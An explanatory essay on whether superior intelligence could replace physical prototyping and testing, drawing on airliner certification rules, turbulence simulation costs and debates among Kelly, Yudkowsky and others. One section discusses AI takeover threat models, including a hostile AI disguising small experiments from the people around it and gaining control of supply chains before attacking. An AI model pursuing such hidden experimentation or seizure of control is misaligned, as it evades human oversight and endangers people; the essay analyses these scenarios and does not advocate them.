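# Whether intelligence can replace physical prototyping and testing in complex engineering design

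## What prototypes and tests do in engineering design

Engineering design means deciding what parts a machine will have and how they will work together, in enough detail for someone to build it. A drawing may be enough for a simple object, but designers of airliners, rockets, computer chips and other complex machines also build prototypes and run physical tests, because a first design is usually wrong somewhere. A prototype is a physical version of all or part of a design, built to learn something before committing to the final product. A physical test is a measurement on real hardware, which can be anything from a small sample of metal to a complete aircraft in flight.

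Prototyping and testing are slow and expensive. A much more intelligent designer might get the machine right in one attempt, or after far fewer tests. That designer could be a person, an AI system or a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind that reasons far better than any human in nearly every field. How much of the time and expense comes from the limits of human designers depends on what the tests are for. Airliners are a useful example because aviation authorities publish what manufacturers must test and why.

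### An airliner from requirements to certificate

Design starts with requirements. An airline wants a certain number of seats and a certain range, and the authorities want the aircraft to stay controllable when an engine fails. Comparing these requirements already exposes conflicts, because more range takes more fuel, which makes the aircraft heavier. In the concept stage, designers then settle the large choices, such as the number of engines and where to mount them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Flight Testing*, they work from historical data and very crude estimates, and narrow the uncertainty later with better analysis, wind tunnel work and ground tests. A concept study can still show that an idea is hopeless, for instance because the aircraft could never lift the fuel it needs.

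In detailed design, engineers choose the shape, material and position of every part, and they do much of their calculation at this stage. A simulation uses a computer to calculate how a design would behave, based on equations and measured data. For example, it can calculate how far a wingtip will bend from the stiffness of the alloy and the forces on the wing. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulates how air or another fluid flows around or through a design. The program divides the air around an aircraft into a very large number of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them, which gives engineers results such as the pressure at each point of the wing in cruise. Designers use these tools to discard bad shapes and find overloaded parts before making any parts.

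Component tests supply facts that engineers assumed in their calculations. Engineers usually work up a pyramid of tests. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the pyramid as rising from "coupons" (small material samples) through parts, components and assemblies to the full-scale structure. A coupon test shows a material's strength and how much it varies between samples. A test of a joint or a wing panel shows how several pieces share a load, which is harder to calculate.

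In a wind tunnel, engineers blow air past a scale model and measure the forces on it. They learn how much lift and drag the shape produces and at what angle the wing stalls, and they find places where the computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations were wrong. Because the model is small and the tunnel has walls, they still have to infer how a full-size aircraft will behave in open air. The stages of development overlap. Tunnel tests often begin while the shape is still changing, and designers revise it after a bad result.

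In a ground structural test, engineers fix an airframe, or a large piece of one, in a rig and load it until it bends as much as it would in flight, and then further. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads*, which covers large aeroplanes, distinguishes limit load, the largest load expected in service, from ultimate load, normally 1.5 times as much. The structure must withstand loads up to limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The US Code of Federal Regulations sets the same figures in *Strength and deformation* (2010).

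How much structural testing a manufacturer must do depends on how new the structure is. *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally calls for tests to limit and ultimate load for a new structure, and a limited set of extra tests for one that resembles an earlier design. It may require no new tests for a near copy, such as a heavier version of an existing aircraft with some thicker elements and larger fasteners but generally the same materials and geometry. It treats computer models of complex modern structures as reliable only after full-scale tests have confirmed them. If test results differ from predictions, the FAA expects an investigation even if nothing broke early, and the result may be a corrected model, a redesigned part or more testing.

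Flight tests then show the aircraft's true performance and handling. If these differ from predictions, the aircraft may need a late fix such as vortex generators, small fins that help the airflow stay attached to the wing. Engineers also measure loads in flight. EASA lists several that analysts typically predict badly: loads on flaps and other high-lift devices, twisting forces at the hinges of control surfaces, and buffeting of the tail in disturbed air. Some methods for predicting buffeting loads have very little theory behind them and simply extrapolate flight measurements to more extreme conditions. Load measurements generally need not go beyond about 80% of limit load, and engineers can't produce a gust of a chosen speed, so they still have to calculate the extremes for an aircraft that has already flown.

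Certification, the regulator's formal approval of the design, runs alongside most of this. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, from a first briefing to permission for mass production. The regulator decides which rules apply to the aircraft, and the manufacturer plans how to show compliance with each by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Inspectors later check that the prototypes match the design, and the manufacturer must deal with any anomalies found in testing. US rules, in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2026), require at least 300 hours of flight testing if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. Certification flights typically add about a year, according to Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, with reports and documents filling the last months. The FAA says certification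 takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended type. It can take longer. Boeing's 777-9 first flew in 2020, and in November 2026 Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described another delay to its certification.

### How far a calculation can stand in for a test

A calculation is usually much cheaper than a test flight, so manufacturers would like authorities to accept more calculations as evidence. The industry calls this certification by analysis. Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, write that aircraft certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing. But they note that the nuclear industry commonly certifies by analysis because its tests are so risky and costly, and that aircraft manufacturers have certified large antenna installations this way since the early 2000s.

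A simulation can be wrong because the computer solved the equations badly or because the equations do not describe the world. Verification checks how well the computer solved the equations. If an engineer halves the size of the CFD cells and the computed drag hardly changes, that is some reason to think the program solved them correctly. Validation checks the simulation against the real world. For example, *Research and Development on Aircraft Certification DX(Flyability)* (2025), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, describes a project to compare computed predictions of an aircraft's trim and stability with flight test data.

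Engineers also use the terms "verification" and "validation" for finished products. In NASA's *Product Verification*, part of the agency's systems engineering guidance, verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it is the product the customer needed. An aircraft can pass verification but fail validation if its specification didn't describe what the customer needed.

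Model error is the gap between simulation and reality that remains even when the computer solves the equations exactly. The usual CFD method for airliners computes an averaged flow and uses an approximate formula for the small swirls of turbulence. If the formula is inaccurate where air breaks away from the wing, a finer grid will not correct the error. Suppose CFD gives a drag of 100 units on a coarse grid and settles at 98 as the cells shrink, while the wind tunnel gives 103. The 2-unit change is calculation error, which verification can catch. The remaining 5-unit gap is model error, give or take any error in the tunnel measurement.

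Bekemeyer and colleagues rank model error, which they call model form uncertainty, among the most important sources of uncertainty in certification by analysis, and note that validation needs physical data. A designer who skips a flight test has no data from that flight, so has to estimate the model's error there from conditions that do have data. One difficulty they list is applying the error measured for air flowing over a simplified bump to a bump on an aircraft. Alonso, a co-author of a 2021 guide to the subject, said in Aerospace America that for many of the situations that certification covers, predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests and nobody knows their margin of error.

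Design margin, meaning extra strength or capacity, is an older way to cover the same gaps in the designer's knowledge. If the largest load that a fitting will meet in service is 40 kilonewtons, a factor of safety of 1.5 raises the required strength to 60. A fitting that breaks at 66 then has a reserve factor of 66/60, or 1.1. The factor of safety typically also has to cover rare events and surprises that nobody put into the calculation. In an aircraft, the main drawback of margin is added weight. A designer who knew more could reduce the margin. It is also possible to get by on knowing less if a heavier and less ambitious aircraft is acceptable.

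### Why engineers test

Engineers run some tests to learn facts that no one knows yet. If neither theory nor existing data can settle how fast a crack grows in a new alloy, for example, someone has to measure it. *Testing in Engineering Design* associates this kind of exploration and learning mainly with radically new products. When a product differs little from its predecessor, engineers test mostly the changes, and mostly for verification and validation. A more intelligent designer might choose more informative experiments, learn more from each result, or notice that existing data contain the answer, but how far that could go is perhaps the hardest question in the subject.

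Other tests find mistakes people make when they fail to apply existing knowledge, such as when an analyst leaves out a load case or two teams work from different versions of the same drawing. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) recommended that the US military look for failures early, under harsh conditions, and cited Ford as a company that works this way "rather than merely demonstrating compliance". A designer who made no such mistakes, or caught them all on paper, would have little need for these tests, so intelligence would plausibly save the most here. That designer would still need tests to catch manufacturing errors. NASA says its engineers qualify a design once but run acceptance tests on every flight unit, because a perfect drawing does not guarantee good workmanship.

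Tests also prove that a design is safe to passengers and inspectors, who cannot directly check what the designer knows. Bekemeyer and colleagues write that a simulation's credibility is "in the eye of the certification authority", so a designer whose predictions are all correct could still have to run a flight test. A long record of correct predictions might reduce the testing required, and so might rules that give more credit to calculation. Under existing rules, EASA may accept calculated flight loads without new flights when the aircraft resembles one that the manufacturer has already flown and measured, provided wind tunnel results support the method. A draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* adds guidance on analytical methods for showing that an aircraft is free from excessive vibration.

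A single test often does more than one of these jobs. When a wing breaks in the test rig below ultimate load, the cause may be a material property that nobody had measured or an error in the stress calculation. In either case, the manufacturer still lacks the proof it wanted from the test.

### Four claims about intelligence and testing

People who argue about whether intelligence could replace testing tend to run together four claims, which need different evidence.

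1. One mind cannot hold the whole design. Engineers who have seen a large programme divide its knowledge among thousands of specialists tend to affirm this, while people who expect AI systems to have far more working memory than any human tend to deny it.

2. No mind can get a complex new machine right in one attempt. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that thought cannot replace experiment, is on the affirming side, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, denies that human failures set the limit.

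3. A better mind would need fewer tests. Most people on either side accept some version of this, as do the companies that promote certification by analysis, and the quarrel is over how many fewer.

4. A good enough mind would need no tests. Few people affirm this outright, though those who think existing data already hold most of what a superintelligence would need come close, and regulators and test engineers generally deny it.

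The claims are more independent than they look. Even if no single mind can understand a whole airliner, a well-organised team might still get one right in one attempt. In a one-shot design, the machine must work when first built, with no prototype of the whole, but its engineers may have tested every valve and material sample beforehand. Someone can therefore believe in one-shot design and still reject the idea that a designer could do without tests. Even a designer who ran no new tests would depend on old ones, since any aircraft designer, however intelligent, would start from strengths, densities and flow measurements that other people took from real hardware.

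## The philosophical dispute over thinking and experiment

Much of the argument over whether intelligence can replace testing has taken place in essays and blog posts about superintelligence. They discuss curing ageing, discovering the laws of physics and building machinery out of molecules, and seldom mention aircraft. But an engineer deciding whether to pay for a test faces the same question of whether a clever enough person already has the facts or somebody still has to measure something.

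### The case against "thinkism"

Sceptics' best-known name for the view they reject is "thinkism", the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, introduced the term in *Thinkism*, an essay published on The Technium in late 2008. He was disputing a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human appears and within days designs proteins that assemble themselves into microscopic machinery. Kelly thought such an AI was possible and hoped it would speed up science considerably, but he denied that it would achieve much by the next day.

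His first reason is that some facts are missing from the existing literature, so nobody can work out how cells age by reading it. His second is that experiments take time that thinking can't shorten. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and although a simulated cell may run much faster, someone still has to check it against real ones.

Kelly also writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. This claim is too strong, because theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before a collider found it. However, their theory did not fix the particle's mass, so physicists had to measure it. Engineers are often in the same position. They know that a metal part will eventually crack under repeated loads, but they need to know how many flights it will last.

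*Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, argues from the history of engineering. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, the *Spirit of St. Louis* took 60, and NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon 134 days after someone first suggested it. These projects were famously quick, but all of the teams drew on decades of earlier work. New kinds of technology took far longer. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 30 years or more to turn LEDs from an experiment into useful commercial lighting. The post concludes that a superintelligence would also need decades to build something radically new.

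The contrast between old and new knowledge is plausible, but these dates are a poor measure of how long testing takes. The post wrongly puts the first mass-produced aeroplane 27 years after the Wright brothers began. Factories had already built tens of thousands during the First World War. The post also counts 40 years from Einstein's relativity to the atomic bomb, but chemists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. As a commenter pointed out, the long intervals also include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, or when suitable materials didn't exist.

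The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that chess programs could overtake people through better algorithms and more computing power because chess has simple rules and hides nothing from the players. Inventors, he says, need knowledge at least as much as computing power, and they get much of it by trial and error. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament of the light bulb. In a follow-up, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee argues that simulation doesn't remove the need for physical trial and error, since an accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data.

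A better-informed designer could have skipped much of Edison's search but would still have needed experiments. Someone with a table of melting points could have ruled out most of the 1,600 candidates and singled out tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal. But tungsten is brittle, and William Coolidge at General Electric needed years of laboratory work, up to about 1910, to learn how to draw it into fine wire.

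### The case that people waste the data they have

A few months before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People read each change as one bit, either "brighter" or "dimmer", and receive 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half. They notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 32 bits and also every 16,384, and infer a grid of 512 by 256 cells.

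After years of work, two theories are left: the grid is either a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space or the output of a simple computer-like process. A second grid arrives after ten years, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. Physicists then work out laws of motion for the objects. The senders live far more slowly than the humans, who eventually learn enough about them to outwit them.

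Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

He grants that finite data set a limit. One bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, and an observation uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks the limit lies far above anything people achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that would take infinite computing power. In it, a reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could work through, gives the simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in.

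Observation plays a larger role in the story than its moral suggests. The first grid never settles which theory is right, and the third forces a major revision of the physics. By the time the humans design machinery for the aliens' world, they have read some of the aliens' physics papers and learned from the aliens' experiments, so they need few new observations. Kelly would dispute the next step, in which their machinery works, apparently without a trial, and it works only because Yudkowsky wrote the story that way.

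*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, uses examples from history. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but Robert Hooke did not describe cells under a microscope until 1665. Such cases are good evidence that people overlook ideas for centuries, but weaker evidence that they can get a machine right without trials. The Montgolfier brothers, who made the 1783 balloon, started with small models and sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before any people.

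*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. Someone who had never seen a portrait of Napoleon could not draw him from those 168 bits. They are only enough to identify one face among the many that a viewer remembers. A mechanic who diagnoses an engine from one odd noise is presumably doing something similar, using memories of engines that ran.

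The rest of the reply is about speed. Laboratory robots can already test 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, though this hundredfold saving is a guess. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments would still have to confirm the models, so the remaining disagreement with Kelly is about how many experiments are needed and how fast they can be done.

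### What general relativity rested on

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that the AI would rate the right theory as fairly likely, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. But the stronger claim is the relevant one for engineers, because a designer can't do much with a theory that is only one of several candidates.

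Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but too weakly for the effect to be visible. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, Newton's law puts the force between them at less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. An AI that had seen only a video of the fall could explain it by a constant downward force, or by a camera on board an accelerating spaceship, just as well as by Newton's law of gravitation.

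Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, using a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Such an experiment must be planned. titotal's main point is that observations have to suit the question, and that someone often has to build the equipment first. In the post, titotal also tricks readers with pictures of an apple and some grass, which come from graphics software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

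One commenter objected that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's law to a mind fluent in the mathematics. The respondent conceded that it could be the simplest explanation for someone who knew everything Einstein knew. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

General relativity was a real success for thinking, since Einstein needed hardly any new measurements, but he succeeded by interpreting a large stock of old data. Decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism lay behind Maxwell's equations, which, together with evidence about the speed of light, had led him to special relativity in 1905. Physicists had shown very precisely that different materials fall at the same rate. Centuries of astronomy supported Newton's law of gravity, so any new theory had to give nearly the same answers. Astronomers had also found that Mercury's orbit was turning faster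 than Newton's law allowed, by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the episode differently in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that Mercury's orbit had already confirmed general relativity before astronomers tested it on new data, by measuring how the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. They say the wait for that test was eight years, but Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published an earlier calculation of the bending that gave about half the right value. He corrected it in 1915 by thinking, without any eclipse measurements, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had built something using the 1911 figure would have been wrong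 by a factor of two.

A theory of nature can also be much simpler than a machine with thousands of parts. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line and applies everywhere, and physicists can favour a theory for its simplicity. But a designer can't use simplicity to predict how a particular sealant ages or how much play a hinge develops. Small uncertainties like these add up. Suppose a design rests on 1,000 independent judgements, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and a single mistake spoils it. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per judgement, it rises to about 90%. More reliable thinking would therefore help a lot, at least with judgements that existing facts can settle. Real designs can also survive many mistakes because they include margins.

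Designers have one advantage over physicists: they can choose what to build, whereas physicists must explain the world as it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in an interview with Lee, arguing that a smarter designer could search a huge range of possible molecular structures for one that would work despite the uncertainty. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click together without anyone measuring them, though they do so because the manufacturer measures its moulds very carefully. Aircraft designers also allow for uncertainty when they choose a familiar alloy or a thicker spar, though this adds weight.

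### Experience as a source of facts

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), another LessWrong post, tries to pin down what practical experience contributes. Let E be the structure of an environment, meaning how everything relevant in it works, and let G be the goal. The post argues that the right way to act depends on these two alone:

action = f(E, G)

Anyone who thinks experience is indispensable would have to add a third input, a record of past trials. The post argues that this record adds nothing once E is known. Someone who has just heard the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre is a good opening move. Trials seem indispensable because they are often the easiest way to discover E.

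The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open how anyone comes to know E. For an aircraft, E includes the fatigue life of its alloys and the behaviour of turbulent air. Even a fully known E may be too complicated to calculate with. One commenter noted that rocket engines have no model as convenient as Newton's simple, accurate one for planetary orbits, and engineers need experiments to construct one that works.

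Another critic complained that the post didn't name one major technology that people had developed without practical experience of the physical world. The author didn't name one either, but replied that a rocket builder could get a rocket right on the first try, without any full-scale prototype, by running small experiments, some of which needn't involve rockets. The author added that nobody works this way, because it would usually be severely cost-ineffective. The author thus defends one-shot design but concedes that it needs tests. One-shot design may even need more tests, if a long series of small experiments has to replace a few large ones.

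A commenter in the same thread brought up pinball, where tiny irregularities in the table soon make the ball's path impossible to calculate. The commenter thought that scanning a table with sensors could replace thousands of practice games, but that somebody would have to scan that particular table. The author agreed and counted the scan as a way of learning without practice, though an engineer would call it a physical test.

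*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives a more useful example for engineers. The post argues that no AI could design self-copying molecular machines without experiments, but raises the objection that an experienced engineer can design a complex new circuit board with a good chance that it will work the first time. The post says this is possible because other people have studied the chips thoroughly in isolation, so each behaves very predictably when used as specified. Nobody has a comparable set of well-studied molecular parts.

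The same explanation applies to larger machines. Success on the first try relies on earlier tests of the parts, and it is most likely when the parts affect each other only in ways that their specifications cover. An aircraft only partly meets that condition, because data sheets cover its pumps and bolts but not the airflow around a new wing.

A commenter on the nanobots post quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table or pull a sample until it breaks, and that no one calculates it. Drexler said they can then use that one figure in calculations for any number of bridges and cars.

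Another comment, evidently by Yudkowsky, argues that this kind of scepticism has a poor record. It says that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, was predicting most such shapes well by 2020. *Contra EY* answered in 2022 that AlphaFold could not handle proteins bound to other molecules, but AlphaFold 3 could predict many of those by 2024. So it is risky to declare a calculation impossible. Still, AlphaFold learned from a database of protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring in laboratories.

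### Six substitutes for a test

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement accepts that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. It compares them to a shopper who spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the errand from three hours to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster overall. The supplement then argues that the remaining hour can be shortened too, and gives six ways thinking can reduce the experimentation needed.

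Thinking harder about old observations may show that they already contain the answer. The supplement's example is AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. That saves a lot of practice on real robots, but the simulation is only as accurate as the weight and friction figures people enter.

A designer may also find a faster test that is about as reliable as the slow one. For example, engineers age a material in an oven for weeks instead of waiting years, but they then need some evidence that the heat does the same damage as normal aging.

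Many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel can replace one slow, reliable test. Averaging their results reduces random error. If 100 independent tests each have a typical random error of 10%, the error of their average is about 1%. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the tests share. If all 100 read 3% too high because they use the same inaccurate wind tunnel model, the average will also be 3% too high.

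If analysis is easy and testing is slow, it can also make sense to run several complicated tests at once and separate the results afterwards. A single flight of an instrumented aircraft can yield data on loads, vibration and handling. But if two possible causes always changed together during the flight, even a perfect analyst couldn't tell from the data which one mattered.

The supplement's fifth suggestion is to build equipment that does the experiments faster. For example, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium that produces them all. The bacterium would be a new design that had to work, so some of the testing would shift to the bacterium.

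Finally, a designer can skip the tests by building something that will function under any of the ten best guesses about how the world works. This succeeds only if one of the guesses is right, and the extra versatility usually adds expense or weight. The supplement's example is the GPS satellites, which it says carried two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. In fact, the 1977 test satellite had a correction that engineers could switch on. Even with this hedge, they still ran a test. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock's rate agreed with Einstein's prediction to within about 1%, and then turned the correction on.

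Of the six suggestions, only rereading old data and building for every case would eliminate a test. The other four make testing quicker or help it yield more information. The supplement's main historical example, the Human Genome Project, also involved quicker measurement rather than deduction from existing knowledge. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after better methods and equipment let scientists map most of the genome in the last two years.

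### The first attempt at a safe superintelligence

People argue about this partly because it affects how dangerous AI could be. Suppose a superintelligent AI turned against people and wanted a technology that does not yet exist. If it could get the design right from existing data, people might have no warning. If it needed trials, it would also need laboratories, materials, time and probably human staff, who might notice. *Making Nanobots* argues that the need for trials could leave years for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It adds that an AI could do enormous harm without any new technology. *Contra EY* also predicts a long delay but still a bad outcome, in which an AI spends decades gaining control of supply chains before it attacks. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions that the book doesn't settle,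 including whether a hostile AI would succeed.

The need for trials is much less comforting when people are the designers. If nobody gets a complex new thing right on the first attempt, people are unlikely to make the first superintelligence safe on the first attempt, and a failure may leave no one to try again. This is largely why Yudkowsky is pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that he isn't calling alignment impossible, and that human science might well manage it with 100 years and unlimited retries. He expects a superintelligence to succeed at once where people would fail, and he sees no contradiction in this because he thinks first-time success depends on how capable the designer's mind is.

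Someone who takes comfort from Kelly has a harder time being consistent, because if a hostile AI needs trials for its machinery, people would presumably need them for alignment. They can resolve this by distinguishing between having no second try after a failure and having no chance to experiment beforehand. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), and says that Yudkowsky often fails to make it clearly. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn from failures before then, since researchers can already study small models of the ways AI systems go wrong. Similarly, the builders of a one-shot machine test every valve before launch. Christiano worries that nothing forces anyone to do this work, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving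 alignment.

If small experiments are enough to develop a rocket, they may also be enough for whatever a hostile AI wants to build, and they are easier to disguise than large ones. *Making Nanobots* argues that, in the short run, the AI would need data so specific to its machines that unrelated experiments wouldn't provide them. This is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it should explain why experiments on weak AI systems would be specific enough to show how a much stronger one will behave.

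A possible explanation is that AI researchers can work in the open, on systems only slightly weaker than the next ones they plan to build. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience* thought the real disagreement was whether people will have to align somewhat superhuman systems before they face vastly superhuman ones. If AI improves in small steps, each generation is a reasonable scale model of the next, but if it improves in a jump, researchers will be like wind tunnel engineers who have to infer how a full-size aircraft will fly from a model that was much too small.

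## What can be calculated before anything is built

A designer who wants to skip a test has to calculate its result, such as the drag of a wing or the life of a bolt, from the laws of physics. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary machines very well, but the designer still faces four obstacles. Tiny errors at the start of a calculation can grow into large ones. The calculation can be too long for any computer. It may need facts that no theory supplies. The equations that engineers actually solve may also leave something out. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

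### Small errors that grow

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a simplified pinball table to show how fast errors can grow. The table has three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces perfectly off the disks, and the player tries to keep it among them as long as possible.

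Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is d/(R cos θ), where θ is the angle between the ball's path and a line from the centre of the disk to the point of impact. Since a cosine is never more than 1, the difference is at least d/R. The bounce doubles it, so the paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R. They travel at least a distance L before the next disk, which gives

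new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

After N bounces the error is at least 5^N times its original size. If the player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, 12 bounces multiply the error by at least 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if the predicted path hits a disk in the middle, the actual path misses it.

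Neither greater intelligence nor more computing power would help, because the rules are already simple and the uncertainty is in the starting position. Better measurement would help only a little. Measuring the starting position 100 times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than three bounces, since three bounces multiply the error by 125.

Heninger justifies the atom-sized limit with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nothing has both an exact position and an exact speed. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle is much less restrictive than that, and the same arithmetic would allow a player to predict about 22 bounces. Dust and dents would spoil the prediction long before then.

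The air around a wing is chaotic in the same way, and nobody can predict where each swirl will be a minute from now. But designers rarely need to know, because lift and drag are averages over enormous numbers of swirls. AI Impacts notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic motion when they can't predict the motion itself. People already build aircraft that fly through turbulence, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments like Heninger's, objects that such arguments prove too much because they also apply to humans.

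Sensitivity is a more serious problem when a single outcome depends on a small difference. For example, dents no deeper than the thickness of the wall can make a thin metal cylinder, such as a rocket tank, buckle at well under half the theoretical load for a perfect cylinder.

### The cost of calculating turbulence

Even to get an average, a computer has to represent the flow somehow, and the work depends on the Reynolds number, Re:

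Re = speed × length / kinematic viscosity

Kinematic viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists being sheared, relative to its density. When the Reynolds number (Re) is high, large swirls break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity smooths them out. Re is about 40 million for an airliner wing that measures 6 metres from front to back and moves at 250 metres per second through thin air with a kinematic viscosity of 0.000039 square metres per second.

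A direct numerical simulation calculates every swirl, so its grid must be fine enough to capture the smallest. In the classical theory from 1941, the size ratio of the largest swirls to the smallest grows as Re^(3/4). A three-dimensional grid therefore needs about Re^(9/4) points, or 1.3 × 10^17 for this wing.

In 2012 Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin revised the estimate for the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface. They found that the number of grid points grows faster than in the classical estimate, as Re^(37/14), or about Re^2.64. For one wing 24 metres long, counting both surfaces, their formula gives 1.5 × 10^17 points. This is close to the classical total because their grid fills only the boundary layer. The cells have to be about five thousandths of a millimetre across, so filling a layer that averages 4 centimetres thick over 290 square metres takes about 10^17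 of them, which roughly agrees with the formula.

Choi and Moin's grid is wasteful, because the smallest swirls are larger further from the surface. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, make the cells larger where the swirls are larger, which lowers the exponent to 2.05. With the same spacing at the surface, the wing then needs about 10^15 points, roughly 150 times fewer, and the reduction comes entirely from working out where the points should go.

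The calculation is still very long. Air crosses the wing in 0.024 seconds, and by Yang and Griffin's formula, simulating one crossing takes about 640,000 time steps. If each point needs 1,000 operations per step, a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second would take a week. On Choi and Moin's grid, it would take three years. A useful average needs several crossings, and a designer wants results for many speeds and angles.

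Engineers therefore calculate only some of the swirls. Large-eddy simulation calculates the big ones and uses an approximate formula for the small ones. A version that needs less computing also uses a formula for the flow closest to the surface.

| Method | Swirls calculated directly | Growth in grid points | Points for the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation, Choi and Moin's grid | All | Re^2.64 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
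| Direct simulation, Yang and Griffin's grid | All | Re^2.05 | 10^15 |
| Large-eddy simulation down to the surface | Large ones everywhere | Re^1.86 | 10^11 |
| Large-eddy simulation with a formula at the surface | Large ones away from the surface | Re | 4 × 10^9 |

The least computationally demanding method in the table needs 250,000 times less computation than the better direct simulation, but its formulas introduce model error. It also needs more computation where designers most need help. *Reynolds number dependence of length scales governing turbulent flow separation* (Agrawal, 2024) suggests that the number of points may have to grow as Re^(4/3) near places where the air breaks away from the surface, as in a stall. A tenfold rise in Re would then require about 22 times as many points there, instead of 10 times as many.

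The computation needed for exact calculations of materials grows even faster. Electrons affect one another, so an exact quantum calculation has to consider every way of distributing them among the available states. Ten electrons in ten orbitals have about 64,000 arrangements, 20 in 20 have 34 billion, and 40 in 40 have about 2 × 10^22. A visible speck of metal contains far more than 40 electrons. Chemists mostly use density functional theory instead. The computation it needs typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, but it represents part of their interaction with an approximate formula.

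One commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* concluded that building and measuring a structure at this scale is cheaper than simulating it. The commenter also suggested measuring a library of small structures and using the results to predict many others, so intelligence would still reduce the number of experiments needed.

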